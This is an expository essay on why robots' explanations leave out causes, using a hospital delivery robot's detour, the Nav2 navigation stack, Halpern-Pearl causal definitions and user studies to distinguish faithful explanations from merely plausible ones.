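# Causes Left Out of Robots' Explanations, and How to Test Whether an Explanation Is Faithful

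## How a robot decides and how it comes to explain itself

Explainable robotics studies how robots can explain their actions to the people around them. An explanation is usually a sentence or two of speech or text that answers a "why" question.

A delivery robot in a hospital, for example, can reach its ward by a 20 m route through corridor A or a 32 m route through corridor B. It sets out for A, but its scanner detects a person there and the planning software switches to B. When a nurse asks why it went that way, the robot answers, "I took the best available route." This is true, because B was the best route available with someone standing in A. But the answer leaves out the detection event, which is the robot's internal report that something is there. Such a report can be wrong, and the robot would have given the same answer if it had mistaken a linen trolley for a person.

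Robots' explanations can leave out causes partly because "why?" can ask for either a cause or a purpose. *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, a survey of the field by Sakai and Nagai (2021), describes a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot could explain that the user's brother drank the cold one that morning, or that this way the user will have a cold drink for later. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sakai and Nagai say that the first explanation answers "how come?" and the second answers "what for?", which they consider the more important question. But "how come?" is more useful to a nurse who has to judge whether the scanner works, and "I took the best available route" answers "what for?" She may not notice that it answers a different question because, according to Sakai and Nagai, people commonly believe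 that a robot "will not lie" and that its knowledge is always correct.

They also point out that a complete account would overwhelm any listener. Every explanation leaves something out, so the complaint against the hospital robot has to be that it left out the wrong thing. Whether it did is a question for formal definitions of cause.

### From the scan to the map

Nav2 is a convenient system for following the detection because its code and documentation are public. It is the navigation framework of the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), open-source software on which many laboratories and companies build their robots. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) introduced Nav2 with a trial in which two robots drove a total of 37.4 miles through busy parts of a university campus. Nav2's cost map, planner, controller and behaviour tree are still in use, for example in the self-driving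 research vehicle described in *OpenPodcar2* (2026).

A laser scanner measures how far each of its beams travels before it hits something. A reading is a list of angles and distances, and nothing in it separates a shin from a table leg. Nav2 draws the reading on a cost map, a grid of the floor in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, a survey by the people who look after the software, give the details. A cell usually measures 5 cm by 5 cm and holds an integer from 0 to 255, where 254 means occupied and 255 means unknown. For every beam, the software traces a line across the grid from the scanner, marks the cells along it as free and marks the cell at its end as occupied. A further step, inflation, spreads a falling cost around each obstacle:

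$$\text{cost} = (c_{\text{lethal}} - 1)\, e^{-\omega (d - r)}$$

Here $c_{\text{lethal}}$ is the cost of an occupied cell, $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $r$ is the radius of the robot's footprint and $\omega$ sets how fast the cost falls. With $r$ at 0.3 m and $\omega$ at 3 per metre, a cell 1 m from the person has a cost of $253 \times e^{-2.1}$, or about 31, the same as a cell 1 m from a wall. The maintainers acknowledge in their survey that the grid "discards a great deal of potentially useful information", but they defend it because it makes planning and collision checking fast on almost any robot.

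Many robots never had the label "person" to discard. The campus robots of 2020 handled moving obstacles "without explicit detection", as Macenski and colleagues put it, though a user could add a detector. Without one, such a robot registers an obstacle only as a cluster of occupied cells. It could accurately report that "something was in corridor A", but "there was a person in corridor A" would claim more than it had established.

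Although the hospital robot has a person detector, its map usually doesn't pass the "person" label on to the planner. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (2020) describes a map layer that takes people's positions as input and draws zones of personal space around them. The planner then treats the innermost zone like any other obstacle. *NORM-Nav* (2026) starts with rules in ordinary language about how to behave near particular objects, such as which side to pass on, and converts them to cell costs rounded to integers. A grid map can also preserve an object's identity. *SwipeBot* (2023) presents a robot that pushes movable obstacles out of its way, and its software links the relevant map cells to an object ID, which the planner has a use for.

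Evidence also disappears over time. One of Nav2's map layers deletes marks that have left the sensor's view, usually after 10 to 30 seconds, so that the map doesn't keep showing obstacles where people used to be. If the nurse asks her question a few minutes later, the current map of a robot using this layer no longer shows that anyone was in corridor A.

### From the map to the motors

The planner searches the map for the cheapest path to the goal. In one of the planners that Macenski and colleagues survey, a step of length $d$ into a cell costs

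$$d \left(1 + w \, \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost}_{\max}}\right)$$

where $w$ is a weight that the operator sets. In empty corridors the price of a path is simply its length, 20 against 32, so the person has to add more than 12 to the price of A before the robot prefers B. Suppose there is room to pass, and the cells on the way past average half the maximum cost over a stretch of 4 m. They add $4 \times w \times 0.5 = 2w$, and the robot switches only if $w$ is above 6. At a lower weight it edges past the person. If the person and the inflated cells close the full width of the corridor, B wins at any weight. The detour can therefore depend on a setting that somebody chose months earlier as well as on the detection, and "best" covers both.

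A hospital that prefers fixed routes could use Nav2's *Route Server*, a planner for networks of predefined lanes. The planner would treat each corridor as an edge in a graph and, by default, score it by its length. An optional monitor checks the cost map along the next 5 m of the route once a second. If it finds a cost of 253 or more, which means the robot's body would touch an obstacle, it marks the edge as blocked and triggers a new search. Because the monitor checks only the line of the route and not the space on either side, a person in the middle of a wide corridor can cause the whole corridor to be marked as blocked.

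The route planner receives blocked edges as a set of ID numbers not to traverse, according to ROS's *Class RoutePlanner*, the programmers' reference for that component. If corridor A is edge 7, the planner receives the number 7 but not the reason the corridor is blocked. The Route Server also lets an outside program close an edge because another robot has reserved it, or raise its cost because a fleet manager's figures show poor throughput there. Any of these causes could send the robot down corridor B, and in each case "I took the best available route" would be true. The change of route can at least be recorded, because the software reports rerouting while the robot drives, according to ROS's *Package Summary* for the Route Server.

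The behaviour tree sits above the planner and is a branching program of checks and actions that determines what the robot does next. The software runs through the tree about 100 times a second. Each node returns a status, such as success or failure, which its parent uses to choose the next branch. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes the default tree, in which one branch requests a path and another passes it to the controller. When planning fails, the tree can clear the map and try again, and if the problem persists, it can make the robot spin, wait for five seconds or back up by 30 cm.

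Until the robot is near its goal, the default tree requests a new path every second, whether or not anything has changed. The person doesn't trigger any check. The planner runs on schedule and returns a different path. The tree has fields for an error code and an error message, but a successful detour is not an error, so neither field records it. The 2023 survey describes another tree, which replans when the path has expired, when the goal has changed, or when a collision or a rise in costs has made the path invalid. On that robot, a developer could see from the status of the nodes that something had got in the way. Two robots can therefore make the same turn for the same person, even though only one has a software event that corresponds to "I changed my route because of an obstacle".

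The controller turns the path into velocity commands, so the decision reaches the wheels as a speed and a rate of turn.

While it runs, the robot's software writes a log, a time-stamped record of messages that remains afterwards. The log may be the only place where the scan, the detection, the blocked edge and the new path are recorded together. But it contains only what the developers chose to record. If they kept paths and speeds but dropped the bulky scans and map updates, no later program can work out from the log that the person was there. The log also lists events in time order, which doesn't establish which events caused which.

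### When there is no obstacle message

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements, sometimes with text. A hospital robot that runs on one doesn't need most of the stages above. Layers of numbers, adjusted by training, turn camera images of the corridor into movements, and no programmer has reserved any of those numbers for "obstacle detected". The network may respond well to the person, but there is no separate message about the person for a log to record or an engineer to look up.

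In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of how robots explain their actions and failures, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) say that the reasons behind a black-box model's behaviour are "not accessible". That seems too strong. Nobody can read the reason directly from the network, as they could read a blocked edge from a list, but an experimenter can erase the person from the camera image, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the robot still turns. Such a deliberate change to one part of a system, with the rest held fixed, is called an intervention. It takes more work than reading a log, but it does provide evidence about the process.

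### Where the explanation comes from

A robot needs another component to write an explanation such as "I took the best available route", because none of the machinery described so far produces sentences. Which facts the explanation can include depends on that component.

Often the explanation is written by a post hoc explainer, a separate program that accounts for an action after the robot has chosen it. Some recent systems use a language model for this. Given the hospital robot's log, the explainer might find a detection at 14:02:11 and a new path at 14:02:12 and write "I went through B because there was someone in A". The log shows that the new path came after the detection, but the explainer has inferred that the detection caused it. With Nav2's default behavior tree, that inference is weaker than it looks, because the robot gets a new path every second and one will therefore closely follow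 any detection.

An engineer can also delete the occupied cells from corridor A and run the planner again. If the planner then returns the 20 m route, the detection made the difference, and the robot can truthfully state a counterfactual, which is what it would have done had something been different. The same calculation answers contrastive questions, those of the form "why this action and not that one?", such as "why B and not A?". The method works cleanly here because the planner is a program that anyone with the code can rerun on an altered map.

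When a robot's controller is a black box, designers may approximate it with a simpler model. Marfil and colleagues describe one system that pairs such a controller with a readable approximation. The approximation generates an altered situation and the real controller then computes what it would do there, so the action in the explanation comes from the controller itself. A system that skips the second step explains its approximation, which is accurate for the robot only to the extent that it matches the controller. Marfil and colleagues class only three of the nine approaches they tabulate as able to answer counterfactual questions.

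A VLA that produces text can also explain its own actions. Its stated reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is the text it writes before or alongside an action, such as "person ahead, use the other corridor". This text may not be an accurate record of the decision. The network outputs both the text and the movement, and training it to produce good text and good movements does not by itself make the movement depend on the text. The robot might write about the person but turn because of something else in the image.

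Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the action. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a listener, whether or not it is faithful.

A robot's explanation could already diverge from its decision process in systems that predate vision-language-action models (VLAs). *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) builds explanations directly from the scores a robot controller uses to choose its moves. The controller contains small procedures called Advisors, each representing one reason, such as getting close to the target or keeping away from obstacles. Each Advisor scores every possible move from 0 to 10, and the controller chooses the move with the highest total. To explain the choice, WHY compares each Advisor's score for the chosen move with its scores for the alternatives. It omits any Advisor that did not favour or oppose the move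 distinctly enough, even though that Advisor's scores counted toward the totals.

In their own worked example, a long move forward wins by 22 points to 21. The robot's explanation mentions its wish to get close to the target and its reluctance to revisit familiar ground. It leaves out the Advisor for keeping away from obstacles, which gave the move a full 10, because that Advisor also gave 9 and 8 to two of the alternatives. Without that Advisor's scores, the winning move and the runner-up tie at 12 each, and the controller breaks ties at random, so the robot might have moved differently without the reason that WHY drops as minor.

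Korpan and colleagues also suggested running their system beside an unrelated controller and explaining that controller's moves with whichever Advisors favoured them. Such explanations might satisfy a listener completely, even though the Advisors they cite would have had no part in the choice. The tests of WHY, run in simulation on trips to 230 destinations, could not have shown whether the cited Advisors had influenced a move. They measured the variety of the sentences, the time to produce them (under 3 milliseconds on average) and their reading level (about that of an American sixth-grader).

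## When leaving out a cause makes an explanation unfaithful

WHY leaves out some of the scores that decided a move. People leave out most of the causes too when they explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain, mostly from philosophy and psychology. One example is a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash. A diagram of the story has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the crash, but people who explain the crash mention only a few.

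People tend to explain an event by its unusual causes. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they prefer "because of faulty seals" to "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion needed both, but every launch has oxygen and most don't have faulty seals. People also choose causes to fit the question, which matters more for the hospital robot.

### The question decides which causes matter

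According to Miller, someone who asks "why P?" nearly always means "why P rather than Q?" He calls P the fact and Q the foil, which is what the questioner expected instead. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has many possible foils. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

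*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

"I took the best available route" is the same kind of answer. It would answer "why B and not the long way round past the lifts?" but not "why B and not A?", because the robot's preference for the best route normally sends it through A. Miller's test for such answers is the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, which requires an answer to cite a cause of the fact, and that cause must have no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening. The detection meets this condition, but the preference for good routes doesn't.

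The nurse asked only why the robot went that way, so someone has to supply the foil, meaning the alternative to compare that route with. Miller suggests reading a bare "why?" as "why this rather than the normal case?" *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a work on robots and other systems that plan, more broadly allows the foil to be any plan that fits the listener's own model of the robot. For a nurse who usually sees the robot in corridor A, both readings lead to "why B and not A?"

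Some philosophers doubt that every explanation needs a foil. David-Hillel Ruben, whose objection appears in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), thinks older theories of explanation could handle contrasts without special treatment. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that the answer must then trace an unbroken chain of causes. They may well be right about curiosity, but a detour is unexpected, and they also say that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens.

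The foil can also be something that happened on another occasion, as in "why B today, when you took A yesterday?" Suppose someone stood in corridor A on both days, and overnight a technician raised the penalty the planner assigns to people. Because the detection was the same on both days, the answer is the new setting rather than the detection. A robot could therefore leave out the setting when it answers "why B and not A?" but need to mention it a minute later, when asked why it chose differently yesterday.

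Reading out the whole log wouldn't solve the problem. Miller describes an experiment in which people predicted a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week. When the experimenters added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme, as if people were giving his study hours less weight. Listeners expect a speaker to say what is relevant and no more, which is one of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation. They also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If a porter told the nurse only that he had taken the best route, she would reasonably assume nothing unusual had happened in corridor A.

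### The corridor as a set of equations

A structural causal model gives "the detection made the difference" a precise meaning. It describes a situation with variables and has an equation for each variable that depends on others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and solves the other equations again.

Let $D = 1$ if the robot detects a person in corridor A and $D = 0$ if it doesn't. A detection adds 100 to the price of A, and the robot takes the cheaper route:

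$$C_A = 20 + 100D, \qquad C_B = 32, \qquad \text{route} = \begin{cases} B & \text{if } C_A > C_B \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $D = 1$, corridor A has a cost of 120 and the robot takes B. With $D$ set to 0 and everything else unchanged, A has a cost of 20 and the robot takes A. The robot would not have taken B without the detection, so the detection is a but-for cause under the same test that lawyers use.

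The statement "the robot took the cheaper route" was true of B when $D = 1$ and would have been true of A when $D = 0$, so someone who hears it learns nothing about $D$.

The robot's preference for lower-cost routes is also a cause. Add a variable $K$, with $K = 1$ if the robot takes the lower-cost route and $K = 0$ if it always takes A. Setting $K$ to 0 sends the robot down A despite the person, so $K = 1$ also passes the but-for test. Miller describes a further test, proposed by the philosopher Germund Hesslow, that compares the case to be explained with a group of other cases, here the robot's ordinary trips through A. A good explanation cites something that would have produced the same result in those cases too. The detection passes this test because the robot would have taken B on an ordinary trip if it had detected someone in A. The preference was present on every ordinary trip and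 the robot still took A, so the preference, like the oxygen, is a cause that doesn't explain why this trip was different.

What the listener already knows also matters. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines an explanation as a fact that the listener doesn't know for certain and that, if true, would be a cause of what happened. It borrows the example of a Mr Johansson, who worked in asbestos manufacturing and has lung cancer. Someone who knows about his job but not the danger needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause lung cancer, while someone who knows about the danger but not his job needs to hear about the job. A nurse who can see a visitor standing in corridor A is like the person who knows about the job. "There is someone in A" tells her nothing new, so the robot should tell her that it avoids corridors with people in them.

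### Two reasons to avoid the same corridor

Suppose that a cleaner has marked part of corridor A as a wet-floor zone, which adds 50 to its cost. With $W = 1$ for the zone:

$$C_A = 20 + 100D + 50W$$

With both the person detection and the wet-floor zone present, A's cost is 170. Without the detection it is 70, and without the zone it is 120. Both figures are above 32, so the robot still takes the detour if only one factor is removed. By the but-for test, neither the person nor the wet floor caused the detour. That can't be right, because with both removed, A's cost is 20 and the robot takes A.

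Philosophers call this overdetermination. It can mislead an engineer who tests whether the detection mattered by deleting the person from the map and running the planner again. The planner still returns B, so she may wrongly conclude that the detection played no part in the choice. She has to delete the two factors together as well as one at a time.

Whether a case is overdetermined depends on the numbers, as a few variations show:

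| Added by the person | Added by the wet floor | Cost of A | Without the detection | Without the wet floor | But-for cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 20, takes A | 120, takes B | The detection |
| 100 | 10 | 130 | 30, takes A | 120, takes B | The detection |
| 100 | 50 | 170 | 70, takes B | 120, takes B | Neither alone, only both together |
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 28, takes A | 28, takes A | Each of them |

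Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their definitions of actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event, to handle such cases. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), which itself works through twelve formal definitions, describes theirs as by far the most influential. There are three versions: the original of 2001, an update of 2005 and the modification that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed. All of them have three conditions:

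- **AC1:** the cause and the effect both happened.
- **AC2:** the effect would not have happened if the cause had been different, possibly with some other variables held at chosen values.
- **AC3:** the cause contains nothing superfluous.

The versions differ only in the values at which AC2 allows the other variables to be held. Halpern proves that they all agree on but-for causes, so when the person is the only obstacle, the detection is a cause under every version.

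The original and updated versions let us hold other variables at values they didn't actually have. If we set $W$ to 0, as though the floor were dry, the robot takes B with the detection and A without it, so the detection is a cause. By the same reasoning, with $D$ set to 0, the wet floor is a cause too.

Halpern's modified version allows one to hold other variables only at their actual values. Let $E = 1$ if the effect happens and $E = 0$ if it doesn't. A cause $X$ now passes AC2 if there is some alternative value $x'$ for it, and some set of other variables $F$ (possibly empty) with actual values $f$, such that

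$$E(X = x',\; F = f) = 0$$

The condition holds if changing the cause, while keeping the chosen variables at their actual values, prevents the effect. The floor was wet, so we can't hold it dry when testing the detection. Removing the detection alone still gives B. Only the pair $D = 1$ and $W = 1$ passes, so the detection and the wet floor are two parts of one cause.

The choice of definition affects what the robot ought to tell people. Using an earlier version of the definition, Halpern and Pearl discuss two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. They say that if either match would have burned it down, naming one arsonist explains the fire, but if the fire needed both matches, naming one only makes people ask who the accomplice was. By this reasoning, "there was someone in A" would be enough for the nurse. But she would then expect the robots to use corridor A again once the person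 had left, and they won't until somebody clears the wet-floor zone. The modified version is better for predicting what the robot does next because it keeps the two factors together. Halpern doesn't claim to have found the one correct definition, and writes that "the best we can hope to do is to show that it is useful".

The original version can also wrongly count a detection that never reached the planner as a cause. Suppose a technician has switched off the map layer that passes detections to the planner. The scanner detects a person and the log records it, but the planner doesn't receive the detection and avoids A only because the floor is wet. Let $L = 1$ if the layer is on. The robot takes B if $D$ and $L$ are both 1 or if $W$ is 1, and here $D = 1$, $L = 0$ and $W = 1$. The original version lets us imagine the layer on and the floor dry. The detection would then decide the route, so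 it counts as a cause. Halpern discusses a case of the same form, in which somebody loads a gun but nobody fires it. That case prompted the 2005 update. Neither the updated nor the modified version counts the unused detection as a cause.

The order in which a program checks things can also matter. Software might check the list of wet floors first and consult the scanner only if corridor A is still open. On the day in question, it would find the wet floor, close A and never get to the detection. In Halpern's example of this pattern, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. All three versions agree that Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's isn't, provided that the model has separate variables for whose rock hits. Similarly, the wet floor caused the detour and the person didn't, though the person would have caused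 it if the floor had been dry.

The program that checks in order and the one that adds up costs choose the same route in every combination of person and wet floor, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the robot drive. But they need different explanations. "There was someone in A" gives part of the cause for the program that adds up costs, but it is wrong for the program that checks in order.

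Some methods of explaining robots' plans miss causes for a different reason. In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz examine explainers that follow causal links, in which one action produces a condition that a later action needs. Their example is a robot that passes close to somebody and then says sorry. Saying sorry has no preconditions, so no causal link connects it to the close pass, and an explainer that relies on these links can't give the close pass as the reason. Lindner and Olz add a counterfactual test, in which a fact demands an action if, had the fact been false, the robot could have reached its goal with a shorter plan that left the action out. This test recovers the reason for the apology. But because it changes one fact at a time, it would have the same difficulty as the engineer with overdetermined actions.

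### A convincing answer and an accurate one

Causal definitions determine what an explanation should report, but not whether listeners will believe it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers on language-processing systems kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to be the program's reasoning. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because she has no reason to doubt it.

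Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the program's reasoning would already understand the program and wouldn't need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation than without it doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what its answer depended on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with the program's reasoning.

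Still, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in several language models' explanations on two tasks. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the plausibility, and the researchers urge caution because their sample was small. Even a strong correlation wouldn't help the nurse much, because she needs to know about one detour, and the explanation of that detour may be an exception.

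*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes a stricter view and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because being convincing is a goal of the explainer and not a property of the explanation. This objection applies to "I took the best available route" if the manufacturer chose the sentence because it reassures people. Miller uses the neutral term "justification" for a statement that says why a decision was good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

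But the sentence is also true, since the planner did choose the lowest-cost route, so it is awkward to call it unfaithful. It misleads as an answer to "why B and not A?" because it then implies that the preference for good routes made the difference, which misdescribes the process. The same sentence would be a faithful answer to "how do you choose your routes?"

An explanation can also be partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation approximates and loses information, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the program's reasoning. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. An explainer that always mentions detections but never wet floors would be reliable on dry days, and its designers could report that it is reliable under those conditions.

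Jacovi and Goldberg also list the assumptions behind existing tests, and the corridor is a counterexample to one of them. Many researchers assume that two programs make the same decisions only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two such programs differently is unfaithful. But the program that adds up costs and the program that checks in order always make the same decisions while reasoning differently, so a faithful method has to explain them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption is valid.

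### When the scanner is wrong

Suppose now that the floor is dry and nobody is in corridor A, only a linen trolley that the scanner has classified as a person. Let $P = 1$ if a person is in the corridor and $T = 1$ if a trolley is, with each 0 otherwise. The scanner can't tell them apart, so $D = 1$ if either is there. Here $P = 0$, $T = 1$ and $D = 1$, and the robot takes B.

"There was a person in A" can't be the cause because it didn't happen, so it fails AC1. The detection did happen, and without it the robot would have taken A. "My scanner reported a person in A" is therefore a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that allows for such explanations. She distinguishes a faithful description of a model's decision from correct reasons for solving the task, which don't depend on how the model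 decided.

An evaluator who checked the robot's statements against a video of the corridor could easily prefer the less faithful explanation. The video shows no person, so she might mark down "my scanner reported a person" and accept "I took the best available route", which contradicts nothing in the video. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this kind of test. An explainer has to account for wrong decisions as well as right ones, and a test that compares explanations with the correct answer rewards it for giving the reasons a system should have had.

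The words "my scanner reported" matter more for a robot than for a person. Miller reviews work by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues on the difference between "she went back because the key is in the house" and "she went back because she thinks the key is in the house". When people talk about themselves, they usually drop "I think", and listeners supply it. If a porter says "there was someone in A", listeners take this as his impression. If Sakai and Nagai are right that people commonly take a robot's knowledge to be always correct, listeners won't supply the missing "I think" for a robot, so it has to state the source of its belief.

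A robot can't report a perception failure that it isn't aware of, as Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights*. Their robot had picked up the wrong object and had also driven around an obstacle. It went back over its actions and said where things had happened. With its gripper above the object, it said that it had picked up a gearbox bottom "from here", so an onlooker could see that the object was something else. It explained its detour by saying that there had been "something on the floor in front of me on my left". In the hospital, the robot could say "my scanner reported a person in corridor A, by the linen store", and the nurse could then go and find the trolley.

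### Human reasons or the robot's own

Some researchers think that explanations needn't come from the process that chose the action. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played the video game Frogger, and trained a neural network to turn a game-playing program's situations and moves into what a player might say. They called the results rationalisations and didn't present them as a record of how the program had decided.

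There is a good case for this approach. People explain themselves without describing their neural activity, and nobody calls them dishonest for it. A list of map costs is accurate but useless to most listeners, and Miller says that showing somebody a chain of causes isn't necessarily an explanation. He adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes work better than the true cause if the purpose is to win a person's trust or get them to act well. Strict faithfulness is also unattainable, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, so the alternative to a rationalisation is another imperfect account that may be harder to follow.

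The opposing demand is that an explanation should come from the system's own process. Jacovi and Goldberg report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument for building models that people can interpret directly rather than explaining black boxes afterwards. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues tried to get closer to the process in self-driving cars. They produced "introspective" explanations by training a text generator to attend to the same parts of the camera image as the network controlling the car, so that its sentences would be about those parts.

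Rationalisation is weak because it takes its reasons from people, and robots go wrong in ways that people don't. If a company trains an explainer on the remarks of hospital porters, who mostly avoid a corridor because somebody is in the way, the explainer will tend to give that reason when the robot takes a detour. The reason will often be right, but the explainer will also give it when a fleet manager has closed the corridor. And since porters don't mistake linen trolleys for people, the explainer can't learn from their remarks to report that the scanner may have misidentified one. The nurse most needs an explanation in cases like these, where the explainer would be least reliable.

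An explanation taken from the system's own process can still be unfaithful. WHY used the controller's own scores but left out one that affected the result. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, which Kim and colleagues relied on. Researchers had treated attention as showing how a network reasons, but later work cast doubt on this. A controller can attend to a pedestrian but brake because of the traffic light, so an explanation based on attention could give the wrong cause.

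Much of the disagreement is about what explanations are for. Somebody playing a game alongside a program may want a companion whose remarks make sense, and an invented reason does little damage there. The nurse wants to know whether the scanner works and which way the next robot will go, so she needs the real cause, though not in technical language. A porter might say "Someone was in the way," and the same words from a robot are faithful if it has checked that a detection changed the route. Designers can phrase explanations the way people do while reporting what actually caused the robot's behavior.

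### Which omissions do harm

These arguments suggest that leaving out a causal factor does harm when the factor is part of what caused the robot to do what it did rather than the foil, when the listener can't infer it from the explanation and what she knows or can easily check, and when knowing it would change what she does or expects. Halpern's modified definition can be used to determine whether a factor is part of the cause. The criterion covers only factors inside the robot, such as detections, settings and rules, because a robot that has mistaken a trolley for a person can't be expected to report the trolley.

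In the original example, with a person in A and a dry floor, "I took the best available route" meets every part of the criterion. Without the detection, the robot would have taken A instead of B. The nurse can't infer the detection from the answer, which would also fit a closure by the fleet manager or a change of settings. If she knew about it, she could check corridor A and report a faulty scanner if she found only a trolley.

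When there is both a person and a wet floor in corridor A, "my scanner reported someone in A" leaves out half of the cause. Whether this does harm depends on the nurse. If she put out the wet-floor sign herself and knows that robots avoid such zones, she can supply the missing half. If she is about to send another robot and thinks that corridor A will be open once the visitor leaves, the omission will mislead her. But if the program checks for wet floors first and never consulted the scanner, the robot should mention only the floor, because giving the detection as the reason would be unfaithful.

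The cost that the planner assigns to a person is a harder case. The robot would have taken corridor A despite the person if this cost had been set low enough, so the setting of 100 is a but-for cause of the detour, just as the detection is. The nurse has no way of knowing about the setting, but she can't change it, and she doesn't need to hear about it if she only wants to know whether the scanner works. A technician who is trying to find out why the robots make so many detours needs the number. So "my scanner reported a person in corridor A" is a good explanation for the nurse but omits the cause the technician is looking for.

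## Experiments with people: what users misjudge when the cause is missing

A nurse who hears "I took the best available route" may be satisfied with the answer, and may trust the robot more because it answered her at all. She may then send the next robot into corridor A, where it will turn back. An explanation can improve a user's satisfaction, trust or ability to predict the robot correctly while leaving the other two unchanged or making them worse. In their methods for testing explanations, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) likewise treat a user's satisfaction and her mental model (her picture of how the system works) as separate measures.

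Many experiments with robots test diagnosis rather than prediction. They ask people why a robot did something when the experimenters already know the answer. The nurse needs a diagnosis to judge whether the scanner works and a prediction to plan the next delivery. Someone who gets the cause wrong will probably predict wrongly too, but these experiments don't check that.

### When the cause has left the scene

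Zhao Han and Holly Yanco tested 665 people with a robot that explained its actions after the objects that would have made sense of them had moved or gone. The nurse has the same problem if she arrives after the visitor has left corridor A. The robot, described earlier, had been making a kit of gearbox parts. It had mistaken a torn piece of wood for one of the parts and picked it up, put a part in the wrong section of a tray, and driven around an obstacle.

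The robot could help people by repeating its movements, by speaking, and by projecting images onto its surroundings. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) describes how this works. While the robot is in a chosen part of its behaviour tree, the software records messages such as wheel commands, laser readings and planned paths in a database. It later plays them back with their original timing. For the detour, the robot drove the same curve again while a projector drew the old laser points in yellow and the old path as purple arrows on the empty floor.

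Han and colleagues measured whether people could infer each missing fact, how confident they were and how quickly they did it. Replay, speech and projection together worked best overall. Projection was the best single aid for the detour, and 60% of participants could infer the reason from it alone. Speech was the best single aid for the misplaced part, perhaps because the robot could name the section of the tray. For the wrongly grasped object, speech or projection helped more people answer quickly, but more people also reported that they couldn't get the answer from them. Physical replay was slow but made the inferences accurate. Han and colleagues describe their findings on participants' trust and workload ratings as inconclusive.

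In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) put 24 people in a room with a robot that moved blocks, and compared four kinds of explanation across four kinds of failure. The results agreed with an earlier online study. People preferred speech because it resembled human communication, but this preference doesn't show that they understood the failures better.

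Replay has an advantage over a sentence written afterwards because it uses what the robot recorded at the time. A projector that plays back old laser points can't add an obstacle that the scanner never registered. But the viewer still has to infer that the obstacle caused the detour. If a fleet manager had closed the direct path while a box happened to be lying beside it, the projector would show the same yellow points and purple arrows on the floor.

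### True sentences that suggest the wrong cause

Han and Yanco's participants knew they were looking for something missing, but the nurse doesn't know to look, so she may take an incomplete answer as complete.

In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues tested incomplete answers with 186 people online. Each person watched three videos of a robot trying to fetch a screw and put it in a caddy (a tray). The robot failed because an experimenter had emptied the screw bin, moved the bin or put the caddy out of reach. In one video the robot said only, "I could not complete my task." In another it said what had failed, using template sentences such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". In the third, software continuously checked conditions that the task depended on, and the robot named the one that no longer held. Participants then chose the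 cause of the failure from a list. The table gives the share who chose correctly.

| What had happened | Robot said only that it failed | Robot said what failed | Robot said why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Somebody had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

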